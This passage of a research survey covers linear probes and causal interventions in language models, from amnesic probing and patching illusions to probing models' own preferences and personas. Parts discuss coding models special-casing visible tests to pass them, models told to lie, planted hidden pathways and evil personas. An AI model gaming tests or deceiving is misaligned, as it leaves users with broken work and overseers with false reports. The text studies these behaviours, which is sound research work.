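They tested the theory on an image network pretrained on 98 categories and fine-tuned on two new ones. Changing the scale of the starting weights affected accuracy on new images broadly as the theory predicts. But they did not control which features the old and new categories shared, so the experiment does not show which of two competing features the network would rely on. The theory also concerns how much the pretraining task depended on a feature, which may differ from how easily a probe can read it.

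### Following concepts through pretraining

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, compared decodability with a more direct sign that a concept matters to training. They fitted linear probes for 12 concepts, such as parts of speech and word frequency, at 19 points in the pretraining of two Pythia language models. They also computed the gradient of the next-word loss with respect to the activations, which gives the directions in which a small change would affect the loss most. Their measure, Concept Energy, compares the two:

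Concept Energy = log₂(concept's share of the gradient / share expected by chance) − the same quantity for a control probe

The control probe learns a random label for each word. In a residual stream with 1,000 coordinates, a random direction captures 0.1% of the squared gradient on average. If the concept's direction captured 0.8% and the control's 0.2%, the Concept Energy would be 3 − 1 = 2.

Concept Energy first peaked before decodability rose fastest for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. But the order depends on how Concept Energy is dated. When Wang and colleagues used the point at which a concept had accumulated half of its total Concept Energy, instead of the first peak, Concept Energy came first for only 4 of the 12 concepts in each model.

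How the models changed later in training is more direct evidence about reliance. Early on, they predicted each word roughly in proportion to how common it is. The match was closest at step 256 of 143,000 in the smaller model and step 128 in the larger one. Their predictions then moved away from that pattern, while word frequency remained highly decodable. The models may still have used word frequency as one input to better predictions, but the probe's score barely changed even though their behaviour changed a lot.

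Concept Energy measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in certain directions, but Wang and colleagues warn against citing it as evidence that a model uses a concept.

### When two goals fit the same training data

Suppose a coding model earns reward for passing tests, and in training its programs pass exactly when they solve the task. If "pass the tests" is easier to extract from the model than "solve the task" before reward training starts, the experiments on competing features suggest the trained model is more likely to aim to pass the tests.

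The maze network that learned to go to the top-right corner instead of the cheese fits this idea loosely, since probes could locate the corner even in a network with random weights. But nobody compared how easily probes could locate the corner and the cheese before training. A proper test would make that comparison, train many copies of the network on mazes with the cheese in the corner, and check whether the comparison predicts where the copies go when the cheese is elsewhere.

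The experiments on language models did not test goals in this sense. In the work by Lovering and colleagues, the competing features were properties of a sentence that the model only had to label. Cruz and colleagues used a reward, but their features were properties of the prompt that indicated which sentiment to produce, so GPT-2 was learning when to write positive text. A test of goals would need competing features that are properties of the outcomes the model can bring about, such as whether its program works or only passes its tests.

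In reinforcement learning, a model's behaviour also affects which examples it learns from. The share of counterexamples was fixed in these experiments, but a coding model that tries special-casing the tests will produce programs that pass without solving the task. If the reward depends only on the tests, those programs reinforce passing the tests over solving the task, however easily the model can extract whether a program solves the task.

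Finally, it is hard to guess which concept would be easier to extract from a current model. BERT and GPT-2 are tiny by today's standards, and the RoBERTa experiments suggest that more pretraining can shift a model's preference from superficial features to more abstract ones. A model trained on a lot of code may represent "this program is correct" about as clearly as "this program passes", in which case extractability would give little reason to expect either goal over the other.

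## Intervening on the direction the probe finds

Experimenters can test whether a model uses a concept by changing its activations along the direction the probe finds. They can remove the activation's component along that direction (ablation), add to it (steering), or replace it with the component from another input (patching).

### Ablation, steering and patching

Let h be the activation and v the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. Ablation computes

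h′ = h − (v · h) v

and steering computes

h′ = h + αv

where α is the dose.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a toy network that takes a number x, computes three hidden units h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit holds x but does not affect the output. The second is always 0, though changing it would change the output. Only the third carries x to the output.

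A ridge probe for x splits its weight equally between the first and third units, because they are identical, so v is (0.71, 0, 0.71). If x is 4, ablating v turns (4, 0, 4) into (0, 0, 0), and the output falls from 4 to 0. Steering with α = 1.41 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. The probe's direction passes both tests, although half its weight is on a unit that doesn't affect the output. Ablating the first unit alone leaves the output at 4, even though a probe can read x from that unit perfectly.

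If ablation changes behaviour, the model probably depends on something that lies along the direction. If steering changes behaviour, the direction can control that behaviour, but the model may not normally use the direction that way. Adding 1 to the toy network's second unit raises the output from 4 to 6, even though that unit's value never changes when the network runs normally. The two tests can give different results, as they did for the maze network's cheese vector, where subtracting the vector changed the mouse's route and adding it had no effect.

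Both operations involve an arbitrary choice. Ablation sets the component along v to zero, which may be a very unusual value, so many experimenters set it to its average instead. Steering needs a dose. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, chooses the dose so that the probe reads the value the concept would have had in a different situation. For a probe with weights w and reading r, and a desired reading t, the smallest such shift is

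h′ = h + (t − r) w / ‖w‖²

Patching takes its values from a real input, as when Marks and Tegmark copied activations from a true statement into the run on a false one. To patch only the component along v from input A into input B, the experimenter computes

h′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

### Amnesic probing

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues used ablation to test whether BERT needs the grammatical properties that probes find in it. In a procedure called iterative nullspace projection, they fitted a linear classifier for a property, removed the directions it relied on, and fitted a new classifier to what was left. They repeated this until no classifier did appreciably better than always predicting the most common label, then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction step. In the main experiment, BERT's input included the words it had to predict, and it got 94% of them right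 before ablation.

Any large change to the activations might hurt performance, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. As a further control, they gave the property's labels back to the model and retrained the output step, to check that the missing property had caused the drop in performance.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three of the six properties with more precise removal methods. One of these, mean projection, removes a single direction per class, the difference between that class's mean and the mean of the rest. The table gives percentages, except for the number of directions.

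| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed in 2021 | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | Word accuracy after mean projection | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | – | – |
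| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | – | – |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | – | – |

Probes identified phrase boundaries with 83–85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for guessing, but removing the boundary information from BERT did not hurt its performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information in earlier layers and no longer need it at the point where they removed it.

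They also report that probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal. I put less weight on this because it rests on only six properties and uses raw accuracy. Always guessing the most common label is 86% accurate for named entities but only 11% accurate for dependency labels. Scoring the same probes by their gain over guessing gives a rank correlation with the damage of about 0.77. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence that a decodable property can be unimportant to the task.

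The large losses reported in 2021 are also misleading. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties. With mean projection, targeted removal did more damage than random removal for all three, but the losses were much smaller. BERT does seem to use these properties, but most of the original loss came from removing other information along with them.

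### Removing the whole concept and nothing else

The earlier two-dimensional example shows why the choice of direction matters. Its classes differ only in the mean of x₁, but the best probe's direction is proportional to (1, −0.8). After ablating that direction, the class means still differ, and a fresh probe is right 59% of the time. A second round of ablation would remove the remaining difference, but it would also erase everything else in the activation. Ablating the mean difference, (1, 0), reduces every probe to guessing in one step and leaves x₂ intact.

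Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call the two requirements completeness and selectivity. An intervention is complete if it fully changes the target concept and selective if it leaves other concepts alone. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different measure.) To measure both, they fit separate validation probes on other data and apply them to the altered activations:

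completeness = 1 − distance(target probe's output, intended output) / largest possible distance

selectivity = 1 − distance(other probe's output after, its output before) / largest possible distance

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Suppose an experimenter tries to erase whether a noun is singular or plural, so that the intended output is 50:50, and the validation probe still gives "plural" a probability of 80%. The distance is 0.3 out of a possible 0.5, so completeness is 0.4.

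Canby and colleagues tested several methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the missing verb has to agree with "boy". The target concept was the subject's grammatical number, and the other concept was the grammatical number of the noun just before the blank. The scores below are for the final layer, with each method at its best overall setting.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity |
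|---|---|---|
| Linear swap of singular and plural (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Non-linear swap (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Removal by iterative nullspace projection | 0.33 | 0.78 |

No method did well on both measures at every layer. In layers 1 to 9 of BERT's 12, the non-linear swaps gave the best balance between the two.

Removal may score low on completeness partly because the measurement is flawed. No English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the validation probes were never trained on activations like the ones removal produces. BERT's later layers weren't either, which makes their response hard to interpret. When a concept has natural alternatives, swapping one for another is therefore safer than erasing the concept. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same two measures to Llama 3 8B.

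### Patches that open a new pathway

An intervention can also produce the predicted behaviour by a route the model does not normally take. In the toy network, patching the third unit from a run with x = 9 into a run with x = 4 changes the output to 9, as expected. Patching along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) leaves the third unit unchanged and gives activations of (6.5, 2.5, 4), but the output is still 2 × 2.5 + 4 = 9. This happens because the first unit differs between the two runs, and the patch spreads that difference into the second unit, which is normally inactive but affects the output.

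Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go out and John gives a drink to someone. The right answer is "Mary", and the model has to track which name came first. They searched one layer's feed-forward block for a direction along which patching would make the model favour the wrong name, and found one that cut its preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the block's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. Patching the entire block slightly strengthened the preference for the right name.

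Patching along a direction in the residual stream gave a much more robust result. It cut the preference by 141%, so the model favoured the wrong name on average. The figure was 128% after removing the part of the direction that the relevant later components ignore, and 124% for patching the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues recommend intervening in the residual stream, where most probes of language models are also applied.

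Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the test would also class the toy network's third unit as an illusion, though everyone agrees that unit is genuine. Removing the part of that unit's direction that the output weights map to zero removes 80% of its effect. They also note that the 46.7% change in GPT-2's preference flipped only 4.2% of its answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything in that block.

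The reply shows that this test alone cannot expose a false pathway. But the two sides nearly agree that the block in question plays little part in the task. They still disagree about whether a direction that works only under patching is evidence about the network. It does show how the network can respond, but a claim about a model's goal concerns what the model does without patching.

This risk is general. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that common interventions often push activations outside the range that real inputs produce. Such a shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but misleading if it activates a dormant pathway. To study the second case, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test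 prompt, so the models' normal behaviour did not change.

When Liu and Chen searched these altered models for directions that would switch "he" and "she", most of the successful interventions worked through the planted pathways. The share was 81–100% for the three types of pathway that were easiest to detect. An altered activation's distance from its nearest natural neighbour did not help identify these cases. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons working outside their natural range. In unmodified Qwen 2.5 7B, a search that had to avoid the genuine direction still sometimes succeeded, and about 30% of its successes on verb agreement looked suspicious. These rates may be too low because the check can miss pathways that keep every neuron within its natural range.

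### Splitting a truth probe into features

A direction as a whole can affect behaviour even if most of the features it weights heavily do not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) showed this for a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told the model to answer factual questions incorrectly, using "True" or "False", and read its activations at the last token of the prompt. The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

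They used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each activation as a sum of features from a dictionary of 16,384. With fᵢ for the strength of feature i and dᵢ for its direction, the probe's reading is approximately

w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

They ranked the features by the size of w · dᵢ, which is how heavily the probe weights each one, and again by how much a small change in fᵢ would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, so the rankings are related, but most of the features the probe weights heavily are not among those the answer is most sensitive to.

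They then ablated groups of features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activation. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally small groups flipped about 6% if only the probe weighted the features heavily and 1% if the features were chosen at random. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips were not a sign of general breakdown.

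The shared features had an advantage because the experimenters chose them partly for their predicted effect on the answer. But the 16 features to which the answer was most sensitive flipped only 5.4% of answers, possibly because some of them are rarely active.

Removing the whole truth direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the probe had found something that Gemma uses. Sixteen shared features accounted for about two-thirds of that effect. But the probe's largest weights aren't a list of what the model relies on, because the product w · dᵢ leaves out how active a feature is. For example, a feature with a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 0.1 adds 0.05 to the reading, while one with a weight of 0.1 and an activation of 5 adds 0.5. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features using weight and activation together, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers. Weight and activation also don't show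 whether later layers use the feature. The toy network's first unit is fully active and has half the probe's weight, but it has no effect on the output.

Probe weights can also be unstable. A logistic probe for the same task stayed at least 98% accurate in training as the experimenters varied the penalty on large weights. But only about four of the 30 features it weighted most heavily under the strongest penalty were also in the top 30 under no penalty.

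The flips did not make Gemma more honest. In one test with 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Gemma seems to use the direction as evidence for answering "True". The experiment does not show that the direction determines whether Gemma follows the instruction to lie.

### When an intervention has no effect

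A null result is informative only if the intervention worked as intended. Tiwari and colleagues also tried their method on a probe that detects code that special-cases visible tests to pass them. The sparse autoencoder preserved only 26% of that probe's signal. Removing features changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstructed activations but almost none on the real ones, so the intervention had barely altered the signal the probe detects. If the model's behaviour had stayed the same, that would not have shown whether the model uses this signal.

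An intervention may also be at the wrong layer, because the best layer for decoding need not be the best one for intervening. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the model Chameleon-7B was informative from layer 0 to layer 15, but intervening had its largest effect at layer 5.

The result of a steering test also depends on the dose and on how the model behaves before steering. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a direction from which a probe read the truth perfectly, but steering along it at small doses had no consistent effect. The largest of these doses was less than 9% of the activation's typical length. The model never answered truthfully in this setting before steering, so the test could detect an increase in truthfulness but not a decrease. In ablation tests, other components can compensate for the ablated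 direction, which hides how much the model normally relies on that direction.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) reports a case where steering and erasure lead to different conclusions. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes fails medical questions after long reasoning, although it usually gets the same questions right. A probe identified these failures with 71.6% accuracy, modestly above the 66.7% from always guessing the more common class. None of 29 ways of steering improved the model's accuracy, which alone would have suggested that the direction was irrelevant. A control with a known refusal direction worked, so the code was sound. But erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, whereas erasing random directions raised it by 0.3 on average. Liu concludes that the direction overlaps heavily with what the model needs to answer at all.

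A probe can also fail because the experimenter reads the wrong tokens. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, probed GPT-OSS-20B for its next move in the text grid world. They used a separate readout to find the points in its reasoning where it was most inclined to write direction words. A linear probe fitted at random positions was 75% accurate at these points and 66% at random ones.

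The table assumes that removing random directions of the same number and size has little effect.

| Probe | Intervention | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Ablation changes behaviour as the concept predicts | The model probably needs the concept, or something removed along with it |
| Decodable | Steering changes behaviour, but ablation does not | The direction can control the behaviour, but the model may not normally use it |
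| Decodable | No effect, though validation probes confirm the change and a known direction works in the same set-up | The model probably does not use the concept for this behaviour at this layer and position, unless other components compensate |
| Decodable | No effect, but the concept survives the intervention, the dose is small or the behaviour has no room to change | The intervention was too poor to show anything about use |
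| Not decodable | Behaviour changes | The model may encode the concept non-linearly, or the intervention may have opened a dormant pathway |
| Not decodable | No effect | There is no evidence of use, but other layers, positions and non-linear probes need checking before ruling it out |

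## Probing language models for their own preferences

A language model can represent which of two options people would prefer without choosing that option. A probe that separates good options from bad ones may therefore be detecting either what people value or how the model ranks the options. Only the model's own ranking bears directly on what it optimises for. The two are easy to confuse because models learn from people's judgements.

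### What people value and what the model picks

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, looked for a direction that tracks how good a situation is. They gave LLaMA-2-Chat-13B pairs of scenarios, one with greater utility than the other, in a prompt that directed the model to consider utility. They tested each candidate direction by classifying new pairs, by steering the model as it continued half-finished scenarios, and by removing the direction to see whether accuracy fell. Logistic regression found the most accurate direction, but strengthening or suppressing it had almost no effect. The difference in means did best overall. The experiment concerns what people value, because LLaMA was judging scenarios by human standards and had no choice of its own to make.

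More recent probes use two answers to the same prompt, one that raters chose and one that they rejected. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, found that linear probes could tell chosen answers from rejected ones about as well in base models, before any training on preferences, as in finished models. Accuracy was around 60% on one dataset, where human raters agree with each other only about 63% of the time, and above 75% on another.

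In the smallest model tested, Qwen 3 0.6B, such a probe matched the raters' preferences far more often than the model's own judgement did. When asked which answer was better, the model agreed with the raters 49.8% of the time on the second dataset, no better than guessing. A probe fitted to its activations on 500 labelled pairs was right 75.3% of the time. The activations held information about the raters' preferences that the model did not use in its own verdicts. The larger Qwen 3 14B agreed with the raters 89.9% of the time.

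Training can also make people's preferences harder to read with a probe without making the model's answers worse. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three small models on preference data with six common methods and probed them before and after. KTO and GRPO made chosen and rejected answers easier to separate. DPO made them harder to separate in two of the three models, yet those models' scores on a general test of answer quality rose slightly (from 6.33 to 6.45 and from 7.35 to 7.39). How well a probe reads people's preferences is therefore a poor guide to how well the model acts on them.

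### Fitting utilities to choices

To study a model's own ranking, researchers take the probe's labels from the model's choices. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" or "B". They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, because some models favour whichever option comes first.

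They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose three outcomes have means of 1, 0 and −1, and each has a variance of 0.5. The model should choose the first over the second 84% of the time, and the second over the third equally often. The formula then predicts that it will choose the first over the third 98% of the time. If the model's choices went round in a circle, no set of means could fit them.

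With 500 outcomes, the fit has to account for 124,750 pairs using only 500 means and 500 variances, so accuracy on held-out pairs tests whether the model's preferences are consistent. Experimenters don't need to ask about every pair. They concentrate on outcomes whose current estimates are close together and which they have compared least often.

The fitted utilities have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every mean leaves every prediction unchanged, so a utility of −2 shows only that the model ranks the outcome below others, not that it dislikes it. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same factor also leaves the predictions unchanged.

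The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples were cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted linear probes to predict each outcome's utility from the model's activations while it read that outcome alone. In larger models, the probe on the best layer predicted held-out choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities did. They conclude that the results suggest "genuine internal utilities".

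The probe result shows only that utilities can be decoded from the activations. Mazeika and colleagues did not change the activations to see whether the models' choices changed too. Larger models also represent many things better, including what people value. The fitted utilities of different models became more similar with scale, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. If capable models mostly agree about which outcomes are good, a probe for "what people generally call good" will predict the models' choices well.

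A model's ranking is more telling when people wouldn't endorse it. "Utility Engineering" estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny this preference if asked directly. But OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's weights, so outside researchers can't probe it for that ranking.

### What a forced choice measures

Any fault in how the experimenters obtained the choices also affects a probe trained on utilities fitted to those choices. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether a model's apparent match with a particular culture in surveys is a property of the model or an artefact of the survey's design. They report significant limitations in the survey approach.

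One worry about utilities is that the model has to pick between outcomes. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also let 24 language models answer that they had no preference or that it depended. These neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of stated preferences, depending on the model. Fitted utilities can represent indifference, since two outcomes with equal means produce an even split. They cannot represent "it depends", which means that the question left out information needed to answer it.

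Mazeika and colleagues found that models often express indifference by always answering "A" or always "B", and that averaging over both orders turns this into a 50:50 split and improves the fit. GPT-4o's utilities also stayed much the same across seven languages, different wordings and labels, and long stretches of unrelated software logs. But all of these tests forced the model to choose, so they do not show what happens when it may decline.

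Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and rewrote each at seven levels, from much less to much more of whatever made it attractive. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. They compared every level with 30 fixed alternatives and counted the cases in which the model's rate of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, this held in 41.3% of cases without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so a larger model is not always more consistent.

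The test is strict because one small dip across seven levels counts as a failure. A model could rank very different outcomes reliably, as the earlier results suggest, and still rank small improvements inconsistently. For probing, fitted utilities are therefore more trustworthy as a coarse ordering than as exact measurements.

### Finding a preference vector

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, went further than decoding utilities. They looked for an evaluative representation, meaning one that encodes how favourable something is to the model in its current context. An ice cream can be good, which is an evaluation, or cold, which is a description. They set three tests for a direction in activation space:

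1. Its readings match the model's preferences, including for new tasks and in new contexts.
2. If the model comes to favour a task more or less, the reading for that task moves accordingly.
3. Steering with it alters the model's choices.

Researchers gave Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and told each model to choose one and complete it. Because the model had to act on its choice, the question was less hypothetical than one about states of the world. The 6,000 tasks included real user queries, competition mathematics, harmful requests and prompts that set values against each other. The researchers fitted a utility to each task. They then used 4,000 tasks to fit a ridge probe, 1,000 to set its penalty and 1,000 for testing. The probe read activations at the end of a prompt that contained a single task, so it had no earlier choice to read back. They call the probe's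 weights the preference vector.

On new tasks, the probes' predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, explaining about 75% and 89% of the variance. On topics left out of the fitting entirely, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. Both probes beat an 8-billion-parameter text-encoder baseline, by a wider margin on the left-out topics.

Removing the main set of harmful requests and refitting everything left Gemma's vector pointing in almost the same direction (a cosine of 0.96 with the original). Removing a set of everyday instructions changed it more (0.71). These results suggest that the vector doesn't mainly detect requests the model would refuse.

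The vector also separated true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and about 1.3 in Qwen, although the probe had been fitted only to choices between tasks. Gilg and colleagues count this as evidence that the vector generalises. It may also mean that the vector represents a broader "yes" or "no", of which liking a task could be one part. Gilg and colleagues mention work by Lu, Song and Wang (2025), who found a single axis in another Qwen model that controls judgements of value, sentiment and truth.

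### Changing what the model prefers

A probe direction that only detects whether a task is mathematics should give the task much the same score whatever the prompt tells the model to like. Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "you adore cheese" and compared the change in the probe's score with the change in the model's choices. On tasks about the subject named in the instruction, the two changes correlated at about 0.95. On mathematics problems about cheese, where the instruction and the type of task could have opposite effects, the correlation was 0.86.

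A finer test used pairs of ten-sentence biographies that differed only in one sentence, which said the character found a subject either fascinating or dull. Of 50 tasks, the one about that subject showed the largest difference in probe score between the two versions in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. Both versions mention the subject, so the mention alone can't explain the difference.

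The hardest case used a persona, a character that the prompt tells the model to play. The persona, Damien Kross, enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. The experimenters paired 500 harmful requests with benign rewrites, wrote an answer that carried out each request, and recorded the probe's score at the end of the answer. In Gemma, harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than benign ones for the default assistant but 1.15 higher under the evil persona. A text-encoder probe fitted to the same utilities and applied to the same conversations scored harmful tasks 3.23 lower for the default assistant and still 1.01 lower under the persona.

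The encoder's score moved 2.2 points in the same direction, compared with 5.7 for Gemma's, so part of the change probably comes from the text of the persona prompt. The encoder did not reproduce the change of sign. However, a change of sign is not always reliable evidence of evaluation, because an instruction to lie did reverse the encoder's scores for true and false statements. The clean reversal on harmful tasks also appeared only at the end of Gemma's answer. In Qwen, and in both models at the end of the request, the difference shrank towards zero without crossing it.

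### Steering the choice

For the third test, Gilg and colleagues added the vector to Gemma's activations at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. They measured the dose as a fraction of the activations' average length. As the dose went from −6% to +6% in layer 23, the chance that Gemma chose the steered task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction at the same dose had no effect. The researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, but the chance still rose by 94 percentage points between −5% and +5%.

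*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier post by the same authors, reported a much weaker effect. Steering shifted Gemma's choices by about 17 percentage points, even though the experiment used only pairs on which the model already chose inconsistently. Neither text explains the difference, but the most likely reason is the layer. The post took its vector from layer 31, where probes predict preferences best. The later paper tried 20 layers and found that steering works mainly between layers 17 and 26. Differences in steering strength and in the choice of pairs may also have contributed.

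A patching experiment suggests why steering at the later layer came too late. The experimenters ran a prompt with the two tasks in one order, saved the activations at the end of the user's turn, and copied them into a run with the order reversed. Copying them at any single layer from 28 to 34 changed the choice more than half the time, but copying them at a layer up to 24 or from 35 onward almost never did. So by the high-twenties layers, Gemma's choice seems to have moved from the tasks' tokens, where the steering acted, to the end of the turn.

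The copied activations store partly the position of the model's choice and partly the task itself. In a follow-up, they changed the choice in the second prompt 84% of the time, and still did so 31% of the time when both of its tasks were unrelated to those in the first prompt. In those unrelated cases, the activations can only have conveyed a position, meaning "take the first one" or "take the second one".

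Although steering with the preference vector works, ablating it from every token left 98–99% of Gemma's choices unchanged, including at layer 23. Gemma may therefore not depend on the vector.

But the ablation was a weak test because it left much of the preference information in place. Gilg and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection to find further perpendicular directions, and each predicted utilities about as well as the first on topics the probes were trained on. Only the first direction predicted utilities on topics left out of training, though the second tracked the utilities of different personas almost as well as the first. They therefore do not claim that the preference vector they found is the only one.

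The ablation's control result is also puzzling, because removing a random direction changed between about 4% and 25% of choices, more than removing the preference vector did. Gemma's activations have 5,376 coordinates, so a random direction accounts for less than 0.02% of an activation's squared length on average, and removing it should have little effect. Gilg and colleagues suggest that removing a random direction may disturb directions the model uses. Removing a group of preference directions at once would be more informative.

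Qwen passed the first test more clearly than Gemma and failed the third. In a pilot with ten pairs and six layers, the largest change from steering was 6 percentage points, and much stronger steering helped little. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and Gilg and colleagues note that steering along one direction tends to work less well in such models.

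| Result | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities of new tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Correlation on left-out topics | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Harmful tasks score above benign ones under the evil persona | Yes, at the end of the answer | No |
| Change in choices between doses of −5% and +5% | 94 points | 6 points at most |

### The model's preferences or the persona's

Gemma ranks harmful tasks low as an assistant and high when it plays Damien Kross, an evil persona, so a probe might have found the preferences of the model, of the assistant persona, or of whichever character is active. Gilg and colleagues compared seven personas, including a mathematician, a contrarian and a slacker. If the preference vector encoded only the assistant's preferences, it could predict another persona's choices only to the extent that the persona and the assistant agreed. It predicted every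 persona's choices better than that. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, but at +0.24 with the vector's readings while Gemma played that persona.

The correlation of 0.24 is small, accounting for about 6% of the variance, and it may depend on details of the method. In the earlier post, a probe fitted to the default assistant at a neighbouring layer and token had a correlation of −0.16 with Damien Kross's utilities.

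The vectors also strongly reflect the persona that supplied their labels. When a probe trained on one of the six non-assistant personas was applied while Gemma played another, its predictions correlated at 0.67 with the first persona's utilities and at only 0.43 with the second's. Training on more personas improved transfer. With 2,000 tasks in total, going from one persona to four raised the average correlation from 0.49 to 0.71.

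Some writers picture every persona as a mask worn by a single underlying agent. If that agent had preferences of its own, the probes' predictions should lean towards them whichever personas were involved. After accounting for both personas in each pairing, Gilg and colleagues found that the predictions leaned no more towards the assistant than towards the mathematician. This is some evidence against the assistant being the underlying agent. The test would not detect an agent whose preferences resembled none of the seven personas'.

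Steering gave similar results. The assistant's vector controlled choices under every persona. In open conversation, adding it made the evil persona more evil, from 3.1 to 4.9 on a judge's scale, while the assistant stayed at the bottom. The direction seems to represent something like "more of what the current character favours".

These personas came from prompts. Results were mixed for characters trained into the weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe fitted to the ordinary model predicted the preferences of all 11 fine-tuned characters better than the ordinary model's own utilities did. But when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist, each probe predicted its own persona's utilities well (correlations of 0.94 for the assistant and 0.71 for the sadist) but not the other persona's (−0.10 for the assistant's probe and 0.05 for the sadist's). The researchers suggest that larger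 models may keep the preferences of different personas more separate, though the two experiments differ in more than size.

The evidence best fits the view that the preferences belong to the persona and that the model represents them with partly shared machinery. Some of this machinery may come from pretraining. In the earlier post, activations from the base version of Gemma predicted the finished assistant's utilities with a correlation of 0.63, although a base model has no default character. The post suggests that a base model may learn to represent what the character it is writing values, or may learn rich descriptions of tasks that later training turns into evaluations.

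Emotions raise the same question of whether a representation reflects the model's own states. According to Gilg and colleagues, Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found 171 directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers computed the directions by taking differences between mean activations on stories that Claude generated for different emotions, and showed that the directions affect what the model writes. A model has to represent fear to write about a frightened character, whether or not anything in the model resembles being afraid, so finding a fear direction and steering with it doesn't show whether the model has a state like fear. The preference vector is more closely tied to the model's behaviour, because its labels come from choices rather than from the content of stories.

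### From a preferred task to a goal

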